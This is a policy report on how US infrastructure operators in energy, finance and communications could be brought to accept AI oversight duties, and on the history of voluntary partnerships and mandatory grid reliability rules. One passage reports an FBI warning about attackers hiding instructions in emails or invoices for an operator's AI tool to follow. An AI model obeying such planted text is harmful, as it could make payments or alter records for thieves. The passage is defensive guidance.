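# Getting privately owned infrastructure operators to adopt AI oversight requirements

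## Who runs US infrastructure and what AI oversight would ask of them

Critical infrastructure includes power lines, banks, telephone networks and water mains. Congress defined it in 2001 as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy sorts it into 16 sectors, including energy, financial services and communications. The Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) reports that the private sector owns most of it. The companies, cooperatives and public bodies that own or run these systems, here called operators, are putting AI into their core work. Getting them to accept binding duties over that AI is partly a legal problem and partly a financial one.

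Ownership varies by sector. Investor-owned utilities supply much of the country's electricity, alongside city-owned utilities, customer-owned cooperatives, and a few federal bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. Banks, credit unions, exchanges and card networks make up most of the financial sector, though the Federal Reserve runs some of the payment systems that connect them. Private companies own most telephone, cable and wireless networks.

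### What a federal agency can require

A federal agency can regulate an infrastructure operator only under powers that Congress has given it by statute, however vital the operator's system is. A company that thinks a rule exceeds those powers can ask a court to strike it down. The label "critical infrastructure" does not itself create a duty. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a proposal to add AI itself to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, and the effect it describes is access to federal services, tools and resources. A presidential memorandum directs agencies and cannot by itself bind a private company.

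Much of the federal work with operators is therefore voluntary. Each sector has a sector agency, a federal agency that works with operators on security whether or not it can regulate them. The Department of Energy is the sector agency for energy, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and can enforce reliability standards for the bulk-power system, meaning the interconnected transmission network and the generation that keeps it reliable. The Treasury is the sector agency for finance, but bank supervisors and securities regulators hold most of the rulemaking power. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the sector agency for communications, while the Federal Communications Commission writes the rules. State commissions regulate local electricity distribution under state law.

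One statute lets the Secretary of Energy order grid operators to take emergency measures, but only during a declared grid security emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the qualifying causes as cyber intrusions, electromagnetic pulse attacks, geomagnetic disturbances and physical attacks. The list does not include a utility's own AI model failing without an attacker's involvement.

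A statute can also take years to reach operators. In 2022 Congress passed a law telling CISA to require reports of cyber incidents. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* says it would apply across all 16 sectors. In July 2026, according to GAO, CISA was still planning to issue the final version that September.

Where Congress has acted, the rules vary widely by sector. GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations on private entities, from 37 agencies. Energy and financial services had 19 each, and communications had eight. Fifteen of the finance rules require firms to report incidents to an agency, compared with two in energy and one in communications. GAO found sector-specific rules in only nine of the 16 sectors, and none for water, though it warns that its search may have missed some rules.

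These counts are a poor measure of strictness. The energy total includes, as separate items, several of the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the mandatory security rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-based body that FERC oversees. GAO also excluded duties to produce documents only when a regulator asks for them, which is how much inspection works. All 117 rules concern cybersecurity. Some apply to AI because it is software, but cybersecurity rules do not usually require anyone to check whether a model gives good answers.

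### What AI does in the three sectors

Energy companies use AI to forecast demand for power, and banks use it to detect fraud. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), gives both as typical uses. Communications companies use AI to help protect their networks, for instance by looking for signs of malicious activity in traffic and log data too extensive for staff to read.

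Any of these tools can give advice or exercise control, depending on where its output goes. A demand forecast is advice when a scheduler uses it to decide which power plants to start, but it becomes control when software sends it straight to a battery site, which charges or discharges in response. A fraud score may send a payment to an analyst for review or decline the card during the purchase. A network tool may alert an engineer or cut off the suspect equipment on its own. The same model, with the same accuracy, could be used either way in each example, and the difference is whether a person has time to reject its output before it takes effect.

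Operators have been more cautious about using AI for control, at least of physical equipment. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found limited use of older kinds of AI in operational technology (the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment) and no explicit example of generative AI, the kind that produces text or code. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) described early adopters putting AI controllers into live operations, and some exploring AI agents (software that takes actions on its own) in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee names no operator, and heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such sites. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that agents also manage complex tasks in telecommunications and banking.

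AI use in infrastructure seems to be growing, but its extent is unclear. Crichton and colleagues could not establish how many of the thousands of organizations in energy, finance and water used AI, or for what. Federal agencies' reports often did not make clear whether a use was live, planned or only theoretical.

### Two kinds of risk

An operator's own AI can fail, or its staff can misuse it. Outsiders can also use AI to attack the operator, even if the operator uses none.

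*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, urges operators to build in resilience before dependence on AI becomes too hard to reverse. It compares failures of operators' own AI in two sectors. A model failure at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut the power. The comparison is fair for those two systems, but the difference in harm depends as much on whether the AI advises or controls as on the sector. A bank's AI that releases payments could do much more harm than a utility's AI that drafts a forecast for a person to check.

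People are already using AI to attack critical infrastructure organizations. The FBI stated in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on December 5, that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world in multiple critical infrastructure sectors. ("Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI, which Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces to an executive order.) One tool, ARTEX, looks for weaknesses in computer systems and helps to exploit them. Attackers had used it since at least August against financial, energy and telecommunications organizations, among others. The FBI did not say which government agencies the attackers had targeted or who was responsible.

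These attacks stand out for their speed. The software immediately rewrites and retries failed requests, uses newly found credentials, and combines several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. The FBI therefore advises organizations to automate some defenses, such as revoking a stolen credential or isolating a machine, and have staff review the action afterwards.

The same warning also covers attackers who exploit an operator's own AI tools. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a supplier's invoice, and an AI tool that reads them may follow them. The FBI therefore wants any internal system that reads untrusted outside material to be unable to make payments, alter records or change settings until a person has validated the step. Its advice to isolate machines automatically but require human approval for these actions makes sense, because isolating a machine by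 mistake is usually easy to undo, while a payment to a thief often is not. Requiring a person to approve every action by every AI system would slow down defenses as well as mistakes.

### The seven duties

An AI oversight requirement is any of seven duties placed on an operator regarding the AI it uses. These duties mainly concern the operator's own systems and outside attackers who work through them.

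| Duty | What the operator must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keep a current list of its AI systems, what each connects to and who answers for it | A utility records its demand-forecasting model, the supplier, the version and every system that takes in the forecast |
| Testing before use | Show that a system works in realistic conditions before relying on it | A bank runs a new fraud model on last year's payments and counts the honest ones it would have blocked |
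| Human control with a fallback | Let staff override the system, and stay able to work without it | A control room practices running a battery site with the AI controller switched off |
| Change control | Review and record every change to a model, its data or its settings, and keep a way back | A phone company tries a supplier's update on a test network and keeps the old version ready |
| Incident reporting | Tell an agency about serious failures within a set time | A carrier reports that an AI tool shut down working cell sites |
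| Supplier assurance | Get evidence and commitments from the companies that supply the AI | A utility's contract obliges the supplier to disclose flaws and give a year's notice before withdrawing the model |
| Independent audit | Have someone who neither built nor runs the system check the other duties | An outside examiner picks ten systems from a bank's inventory and asks for the test records |

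Lee asks operators to test and validate AI as they have long done with control systems, to document where they depend on it, and to keep the ability to run without it. Little of this is new to engineers. Lee wants a fallback partly because an AI supplier might fail in a market downturn and its product disappear overnight. Lee also reports that pressure from boards and investors to adopt AI is reducing the time for testing and the scrutiny of new suppliers.

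Incident reporting is probably the hardest of the seven to specify, because a forecasting model that gradually loses accuracy may never produce a recognizable event the way a break-in does. Participants in Crichton and colleagues' workshop wanted to know what counts as an AI incident, what the threshold for reporting should be, and whether existing cyber reporting channels would suffice. One participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that senior executives toss around, which is a reason for an inventory to name a person responsible for each system.

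### Why an operator may spend too little

Some operators take on these duties voluntarily, but the incentive can be weak. The operator pays for a safeguard, while customers and connected systems bear much of the loss when something fails, as they did in the blackout of August 2003. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about security in general, noting that owners may have to absorb significant up-front costs while the risk is often a shared public concern.

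An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. A utility uses an AI controller that has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a serious outage. The outage would cost the utility $10 million in repairs and lost sales, and everyone else $90 million. Thorough testing and a practiced manual fallback would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 1 percent.

- The utility's own expected saving is 4 percent of $10 million, or $0.4 million a year. It would lose $1.6 million a year by buying the safeguard.
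- The expected saving to everyone, utility included, is 4 percent of $100 million, or $4 million a year. That is twice the cost.

An operator gains from a safeguard when it costs less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the operator's own loss from a failure. The public gains as long as the cost is below the reduction in risk multiplied by the total loss, which includes losses to everyone else. When the cost falls between these two amounts, a utility that looks only at its own accounts will decline the safeguard without having miscalculated, even though the public would gain from it.

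In the same example, any of three changes might close the gap. If the law made the utility bear more than $50 million of the $100 million loss, the utility would buy the safeguard on its own. A fine for going without the safeguard would also work, but if inspectors came one year in five, it would have to exceed $8 million to outweigh the $1.6 million the utility saves each year. Or a regulator could let the utility charge the $2 million to its customers, which comes to $2 each for a million customers.

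A gap in incentives does not justify every proposed duty. If the safeguard had cost $5 million, it would not have been worth the money to the public either. Operators also have more at stake than repair bills, including their reputation and penalties under existing rules, and a bank that covers its customers' fraud losses already bears much of the cost of a weak fraud model. Some operators would like to spend more but cannot. Crichton and colleagues found that differences in money and staff, both within and between sectors, strongly affect how well an operator can manage AI risk.

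The reduction in risk is also uncertain. Lee reports that industrial firms with full monitoring of their operational technology contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. But firms that buy full monitoring probably do other things well, and Dragos sells the monitoring. Duties also have drawbacks. Industry panelists told GAO that overlapping reports to several agencies took time away from responding to incidents and strengthening their systems.

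### Five questions to ask of any rule

Whether a rule changes what operators do depends on five details that its title seldom reveals: whom it covers, who decides that, who checks compliance, what happens when an operator violates it, and who pays.

It is hard to decide which assets the requirements should cover. When the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate critical assets, its national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York entered each subway station separately. According to the Congressional Research Service, a stricter priority list held 1,404 assets by 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. Operators who make the choice themselves are tempted to leave assets out. Bright-line criteria, which are fixed tests such as a size or voltage threshold,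 remove the owner's discretion but can miss a small system that matters a great deal.

CISA's proposed incident-reporting rule would cover operators above a certain number of employees or amount of revenue, plus others that meet criteria for their sector. But each operator would identify its own sector. Operators would send their reports to CISA. Under the 2022 law, CISA can subpoena an operator that stays silent, and the Justice Department can then go to court.

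The operator itself, an industry body, a government examiner or an outside auditor can check compliance, and a requirement that nobody checks is close to voluntary. Only 25 of the 117 regulations that GAO counted require firms to send an agency the results of a review, audit or assessment. To pay for compliance, a regulated utility may obtain cost recovery, which is permission to pass an expense on to customers through its rates. A bank or mobile carrier generally has no regulator to ask, so it must raise its prices in a competitive market or accept a smaller profit.

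## Voluntary coordination between government and infrastructure sectors since 1998

Since 1998 the federal government has relied heavily on a voluntary partnership with infrastructure operators. They share information and agree on practices, but operators face no legal penalty for ignoring those practices. Presidents and agencies created most parts of this partnership without needing a vote in Congress, and they could also abolish them.

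### The 1998 directive and the sharing centers

In May 1998, President Bill Clinton issued *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (White House, 1998), known as PDD-63, which gave the country five years to develop the ability to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attack. Clinton wanted to do this with as little regulation as possible. Market incentives were "the first choice", and agencies were to regulate only after "a material failure of the market" to protect people's health, safety or well-being. Even then, they had to consider alternatives, such as economic incentives or better information.

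The directive gave each major sector two standing contacts, a senior official at a lead agency (the forerunner of today's sector agency) to represent the government and someone from industry to represent the companies. Treasury was the lead agency for banking, Energy for electric power, and Commerce for communications. The two contacts were to help assess their sector's weaknesses, recommend fixes, and plan how to detect and recover from attacks, but no company had to carry out the plan.

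Clinton also told officials to encourage companies to build an information sharing and analysis center. It would collect reports of intrusions and vulnerabilities, remove sensitive details, and pass the rest to other companies and the government. The White House saw the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a possible model, because it pools reports from many outside bodies. Industry would design the center, which would have no regulatory or law enforcement role. A bank could then warn its competitors about a break-in without publicly admitting to it or giving evidence to its regulator.

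Presidential Decision Directive 63, issued in 1998, described a single center for sharing information about threats, but sectors built their own, starting with finance in 1999. The electricity center is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which now also enforces the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, so NERC has to keep the center's staff separate from its enforcement staff.

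### A legal shelter for joint meetings

Companies remained wary of sharing information with the government. *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), a Department of Homeland Security notice, cited several reviews that had found companies worried that officials might release the information they shared. Part of the problem was the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public and publish their papers.

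If ten utilities discovered a flaw in a device they all used, each could talk to a government official alone. But if they met officials as a group to advise them on how to respond, the law might require an open meeting, or 15 days' notice before closing it. The law had exceptions, but many people thought that relying on them risked lawsuits.

In 2002, Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to exempt advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The department first used this power in March 2006, to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Operators in each sector organized a self-governed sector coordinating council, and agencies formed a matching government council, co-chaired by the agency responsible for that sector and Homeland Security. Under CIPAC, the two councils could meet together in private and at short notice,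 and operators could give the government a joint view.

CIPAC had no authority to set federal policy, and companies paid their own costs of taking part. The exemption did not shield CIPAC's records from the Freedom of Information Act, though a former CISA official says in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that people commonly believe it did.

### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

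In 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins tried to add security standards to the partnership. Their first bill would have given the Department of Homeland Security regulatory authority. To win over opponents, negotiators replaced that authority with incentives for businesses that met the standards, as Congressional Digest recounts.

Under the revised bill, a National Cybersecurity Council would identify systems whose failure could cause great harm, such as significant loss of life or a mass evacuation. According to Vote Smart's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, the council would then try to persuade companies to adopt certain practices, and a voluntary program would certify companies that adopted them. Industry groups would help develop the standards.

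The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, still opposed the bill. It argued that the government would be too involved in writing the standards, and that the program would take time and money from work companies were already doing. It also expected the voluntary system to become mandatory, a change it called a "short hop". It preferred two rival bills that focused on information sharing.

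The fear that voluntary standards would soon become mandatory had some basis in the text of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. The bill allowed agencies that already regulated infrastructure, such as the Federal Communications Commission, to codify and enforce the standards, so a carrier could have been bound by them without another vote in Congress. Republican opponents said this removed any semblance of voluntariness, according to Next TV's *Senate Votes to Consider Cybersecurity Act of 2012*.

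The Senate voted 84–11 to take up the bill after the majority leader, Harry Reid, agreed to an open amendment process. In August the vote to advance it was 52–46, short of the 60 votes needed, Compliance Week reported. Lieberman blamed the failure to agree on amendments. He said the Senate could have finished the bill in September if Republicans had accepted a limited list of amendments (Nextgov, *Cybersecurity bill fails to advance in Senate*, 2012).

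A second attempt to pass the Cybersecurity Act failed in November. Reid complained afterwards that whatever the sponsors did was "not enough for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce", according to The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*. The sponsors had given up the mandatory provisions without gaining the Chamber's support, partly because the Chamber objected to what the voluntary provisions might lead to. Sponsors of AI oversight requirements may face the same difficulty if operators expect inspectors to later use voluntary guidance as a checklist.

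### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013, President Barack Obama issued an executive order directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, to lead work on a framework for reducing cyber risk to critical infrastructure. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework a year later.

The first version of the framework sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An operator compares its current practices under each heading with the practices it wants, then plans how to close the gap. Though the framework left each operator to set its own target, it gave engineers, boards, suppliers and regulators a common vocabulary, so a utility could ask a supplier about its practices in terms both understood.

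Some states have since attached legal benefits to following NIST's cybersecurity framework. An Ohio law of 2018 gives a business a defense against data-breach lawsuits if its written security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Choi (2024), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, doubts that the framework is suited to this legal use. A standard normally makes practice more uniform, Choi argues, while NIST's frameworks allow a broad range of practices. Two companies with very different security could both follow the framework.

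*Cybersecurity Regulation* (Dempsey, 2022) describes a related weakness. An auditor can establish that a company has an access policy or response plan, but this does not show how well it works, or even whether staff follow it.

Choi and Dempsey draw different conclusions from this. Choi thinks NIST's retreat from firm software standards is evidence against uniform mandates, because software may be too complex for them. Dempsey favors mandates that mix several kinds of rule, and notes that a blunt technical instruction, such as locking an account after five failed logins, is sometimes best.

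Choi accepts that federal standards have worked for narrow tasks like encryption, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. By the same reasoning, an agency could define an AI inventory or a reporting deadline fairly exactly, but would struggle to write a single test of whether a model is reliable enough. NIST's later guidance on AI is also voluntary.

### Where partnerships have worked

In *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) examined how well these partnerships worked, using public documents and in-depth interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior private-sector managers. They found that results varied considerably between sectors.

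The best predictors of success were regulatory pressure and the nature of the cyber threat to firms' own operations. Competition within an industry also mattered. Agencies built better partnerships when they had a long relationship with their sector, understood cybersecurity, and had resources to help firms. Participants needed a high level of trust, which often began with personal relationships and grew through repeated dealings.

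The first factor is consistent with the incentive gap, since operators spend more readily to prevent their own losses. They might therefore do more voluntarily to prevent an AI failure that shuts down a utility's control room than to prevent a fraud model from wrongly declining some customers' cards.

The finding on regulatory pressure complicates the case for a purely voluntary system. If firms cooperate better when a regulator is pressing them, a partnership may succeed partly because of the threat of rules. The evidence does not show how much the threat contributes, because Atkins and Lawson relied on interviews and documents, and the sectors where attacks threaten operations may also be the ones that regulators watch most closely. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that agencies must choose between partnership and regulation.

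### Trust, speed and free riders

There is a good case for keeping much of this work voluntary. Operators know which systems they can safely switch off and which old devices would fail after an update. They are also likely to speak more freely about mistakes to people who cannot fine them. A council can meet within days, while CISA's incident-reporting rule has taken years.

These advantages are greatest for sharing warnings and working out good practice, and weaker for getting every important operator to follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a near miss costs a utility $50,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of 100 other utilities $5,000. The report saves ten times what it costs, but the utility that files it gets none of the savings, so it does better by reading the others' reports and filing none. Repeated dealings make this harder to get away with in a small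 group, but much less so among thousands of operators.

No one routinely checks whether operators have adopted their council's recommendations, so it is hard to know how many have. Members of Congress surveyed utilities in 2013 and found that investor-owned companies were far less likely to have taken the voluntary measures against the Stuxnet worm than the mandatory measures. Dempsey concludes that decades of relying on voluntary action alone left key systems "woefully and perennially vulnerable".

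Some councils worked better than others. The former CISA official writing in CyberScoop worked with them for more than a decade and describes stagnant membership, advice of varying quality, and barriers to newcomers in some sectors. Bob Kolasky, another former CISA official, told Johnson in 2026 that the 16 sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned.

### The end of CIPAC and the start of ANCHOR-CI

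Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. According to Smart Cities Dive, the administration gave little explanation beyond suggesting that the council was not flexible enough for modern threats. Some other channels survived, including the Energy Department's threat analysis center, but the sector councils lost their legal means of giving the government joint advice in private.

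The oil and natural gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until the department restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Other operators organized without the government in a new coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller's *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (2026).

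On July 1, 2026, the department introduced a replacement called ANCHOR-CI, short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure.

| | CIPAC (2006–2025) | ANCHOR-CI (from July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Councils | Industry and government councils for each sector, plus a cross-sector council | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional councils |
| Who chooses industry members | The operators in each sector | CISA's director approves and removes members and can add others |
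| Open-meeting rules | Exempt | Exempt |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |

CISA's control over membership is probably the most important change. CISA could use it to bring in a vital company that its sector had overlooked, or cloud and data center companies that serve many sectors without clearly belonging to one. The former official in CyberScoop suggests a cross-sector council on AI threats. But choosing a council's members does not oblige them to speak openly, and HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* raises the concern that more federal oversight could make the councils less independent, and so less useful for candid discussion.

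Reports disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. FDD reports that it does, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections and quotes industry representatives worried about the loss. The 2006 notice supports FDD's account, because it exempted CIPAC from the open-meeting law but offered no protection from lawsuits or regulators. Operators may have believed that CIPAC protected them more than it did.

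A separate 2015 law provides liability protection for sharing cyber threat data. A stopgap keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports. Because the law concerns cyber threats, renewing it may not help an operator that wants to report an AI model failure that no attacker caused.

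Meanwhile, CISA is concentrating on fewer companies. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported in November that the agency had picked about 100 for talks on strengthening their systems. An intergovernmental group listed the companies that perform the most important functions. CISA compared that list with five to six years of intelligence on what attackers seemed to value, and the companies that appeared in both got the first invitations. CISA also wants to talk to their suppliers, such as the companies that provide energy and telecommunications to an important port.

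Many of the talks have included assessments of whether a company could isolate its systems and recover after an attack. An AI oversight requirement would call for a similar fallback. CISA could ask the same companies how they would run without their AI, and a company with no answer could say so without breaking any rule.

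## How grid reliability rules became mandatory

US electric utilities followed voluntary reliability rules for about 40 years before Congress made such rules binding in 2005. By then the industry's own reliability council had been asking for enforceable rules for more than a decade and had helped write most of the law.

### The voluntary council

On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and southeastern Ontario. Congress did not pass a 1967 bill to create a council that would coordinate the power system, but according to NERC's *Milestones*, a timeline of its standards, the bill encouraged the industry to form its own council. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, also recommended one. In June 1968, utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC.

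The council could not punish anyone. Compliance depended entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, as First and Faugust (2025), two FERC lawyers, explain in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. A failure on one company's lines could spread to its neighbors, so a utility had good reason to complain about a careless neighbor, but it could do little else.

The 1977 New York City blackout led to the first federal law on reliability, which let the government propose voluntary standards, but it never proposed any. In 1987 NERC rewrote its operating policies to separate requirements ("shall") from guidance ("should"), though a utility could still ignore both without penalty.

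### Competition and the 1999 bill text

In the 1990s utilities began to face more competition and had to open their transmission lines to other sellers of power. This strained the voluntary system. A utility with captive customers could spend money on training or tree trimming without losing business, but once it had competitors, those that skipped this spending could undercut it.

NERC's board first said in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory. After two major blackouts in the West in 1996, some western utilities signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards, but the agreements bound only the companies that chose to sign.

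Two expert groups studied the problem in 1997, one for the Department of Energy and one for NERC. Both concluded that a competitive market needed enforceable reliability rules and that only Congress could provide them. NERC's panel proposed an independent body that would set standards, measure compliance and enforce the rules under government oversight.

The proposal was for a self-regulatory organization, an industry body with legal power to make and enforce rules for its sector under the supervision of a government agency. Stock exchanges already worked this way under the Securities and Exchange Commission, registering firms, disciplining them and hearing their appeals. The grid organization would use utility engineers' knowledge, while an independent board and FERC would guard against utilities being too lenient with themselves.

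Agreeing on a bill was harder. The main disputes were over the role of regional reliability groups and the balance between state and federal power. NERC, its members and the Energy Department eventually merged several drafts into one, which NERC's board approved on February 1, 1999. Supporters of the merged draft included the trade associations for investor-owned utilities, city-owned utilities, rural cooperatives, competitive power suppliers and large industrial customers, as well as Enron, then a major energy trader.

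Members of Congress put the text into several larger bills to restructure the electricity industry. None of those bills became law, so the reliability provisions stalled.

### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, four high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and shut off. A computer error made the problem worse, and the failures spread, cutting power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada. At least 11 people died. Cost estimates range from $6 billion (a 2013 report from the Office of Senator Markey) to about $10 billion (First and Faugust).

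A US-Canadian task force found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Companies had let trees grow too close to the lines. Operators lacked adequate alarms and other tools for seeing what was happening, and their training had not prepared them to react in time. Investigators had found the same faults after earlier blackouts. The task force's most important recommendation was for the US government to make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

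Ontario had made NERC's rules enforceable in May 2002 but still lost power, because the blackout began in Ohio, where the rules were voluntary. On a shared grid, one government's enforcement gave limited protection against failures elsewhere.

While Congress worked on legislation, NERC turned its policies into 90 measurable standards. They took effect in April 2005, still without penalties. That August, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The new section incorporated the 1999 text almost verbatim, according to First and Faugust.

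### Whom section 215 covers

Section 215 gives FERC reliability authority over all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system. These include city-owned utilities, cooperatives and federal power agencies, which are exempt from most of FERC's economic regulation, as FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains. The law's definition of the system excludes local distribution facilities.

A reliability standard can govern how companies operate existing equipment, protect it from cyberattacks, and design planned additions, but it cannot require them to build new power plants or transmission lines.

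The law called for a single organization to write and enforce the standards. In Order No. 672, issued in February 2006, FERC set out how it would choose one. The organization had to be independent of the companies it regulated but give them fair representation. It needed open procedures for writing standards and fair procedures for imposing penalties. It also had to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico, which share parts of the grid. FERC certified NERC that July.

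NERC keeps a registry of the companies that must comply. It can add a company without that company's consent, though the company can appeal to NERC and then to FERC. The usual threshold for transmission is 100 kilovolts. FERC once proposed a broader definition but dropped the proposal after objections. Municipalities, for example, warned that it could bring in hundreds of small entities with little effect on reliability. NERC can also register any company it reasonably considers important to the system, whatever its size.

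NERC's registry usually listed between 1,200 and 1,400 companies. It recently passed 1,800, after FERC pushed NERC to register more owners and operators of wind and solar farms.

### How a standard becomes law

A drafting team made up largely of industry experts writes each standard. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper on reforming the process, NERC then posts the draft for at least 45 days of public comment. Companies and other interested parties have the first 30 days to join the group that will vote on the draft, and the group votes in the last ten days.

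The voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. Approval requires responses from at least 75 percent of the voters and a two-thirds majority of the weighted segment votes. For each segment with ten or more voters, NERC divides the yes votes by the sum of yes votes and no votes submitted with comments. It then averages the results across segments, giving less weight to those with fewer than ten voters.

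In a hypothetical ballot, only three segments vote. The standard gets votes from 90 of 100 transmission owners, 30 of 100 generators and 9 of 10 government bodies, and every opponent submits a comment. The segment results of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 average 0.7, so the standard passes, even though only 61 percent of individual voters supported it. The weighting stops a large segment from outvoting all the others, but a company that owns both power lines and power plants can vote in more than one segment.

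If a draft fails, the team usually revises it and holds another ballot, and may have to do this several times. Once a draft passes, it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

FERC can approve a standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but in Order No. 672 it said this did not create a presumption in NERC's favor. FERC also warned NERC not to submit compromises based on the least effective industry practice. If FERC rejects any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC, because it cannot edit the text.

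By 2025, FERC had sent back only three new or revised standards. In 2007 it approved 83 of the first 107 and asked for more information on the other 24. It also ordered improvements to 56 of the approved standards, which could take effect while NERC worked on the changes. FERC did the same with the first CIP standards in January 2008, approving them in Order No. 706 and directing 106 modifications.

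Enforcement began on June 18, 2007. Six regional bodies now audit companies on NERC's behalf and receive companies' reports of their own violations. When NERC imposes a penalty, it must notify FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless the company appeals or FERC decides to review it. FERC can also investigate and penalize companies directly. The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day. By 2025, FERC's own limit had risen with inflation to about $1.58 million.

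Some of the failures behind the 2003 blackout have since become less common. Trees still touch power lines, but they had not caused another cascading blackout by 2025. The worst tree-related outage since 2003 happened in 2007 and affected about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust say this could reflect the standards or "sheer luck". Major blackouts in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011 started for other reasons, though operators' poor awareness of grid conditions contributed to both.

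### What FERC can order

Section 215 lets FERC order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter instead of waiting for NERC to propose one, and FERC's regulations let it set a deadline. FERC has used this power for solar storms, physical attacks and supply chain risks. It could presumably do the same for utilities' AI tools if it found a threat to reliability.

In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centers and other large computing facilities in their role as electricity users, as Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads*. A set of standards passed its final industry ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. The standards would apply to computing facilities that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according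 to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.

In practice, the line between ordering a standard and writing it is less clear. Between January 2007 and March 2016, FERC issued 819 directives about standards, many of them detailed. Utilities complained that FERC was too prescriptive and that the work was taking their experts away from their regular jobs. FERC answered that NERC could always propose an alternative that worked equally well. Even so, First and Faugust acknowledge that FERC's guidance "necessarily drives potential solutions".

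### Delays and failed ballots

In 2007 NERC expected most standards to take 12 months and complicated ones 15, but the average was almost 22. By 2010 NERC had responded to only about 15 percent of the directives in FERC's first major order on its standards.

Cybersecurity standards could take even longer. NERC spent 43 months developing version 5 of the CIP standards and submitting it to FERC, according to the Office of Senator Markey. Attackers can change their methods many times over that period.

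NERC's faster procedure for national security emergencies still required the industry's approval. NERC used the procedure to propose 25 mandatory measures on remote access to grid equipment, but the industry voted down all 25, so they remained voluntary. NERC later put some of them into version 5. In 2013, Markey's office expected that version to become mandatory in 2016 at the earliest, about six years after NERC first proposed the measures.

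In 2010, the House passed a bill that would have let FERC bypass NERC and require action to protect the grid, but the Senate did not pass it.

FERC tried to fix the problem under its existing powers. In March 2010 it ordered NERC to change its rules so that a failed ballot could not stop NERC from responding to a FERC directive. NERC and several trade associations objected that this would let FERC dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC had to respond to a directive but could decide how.

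### When NERC's board can act

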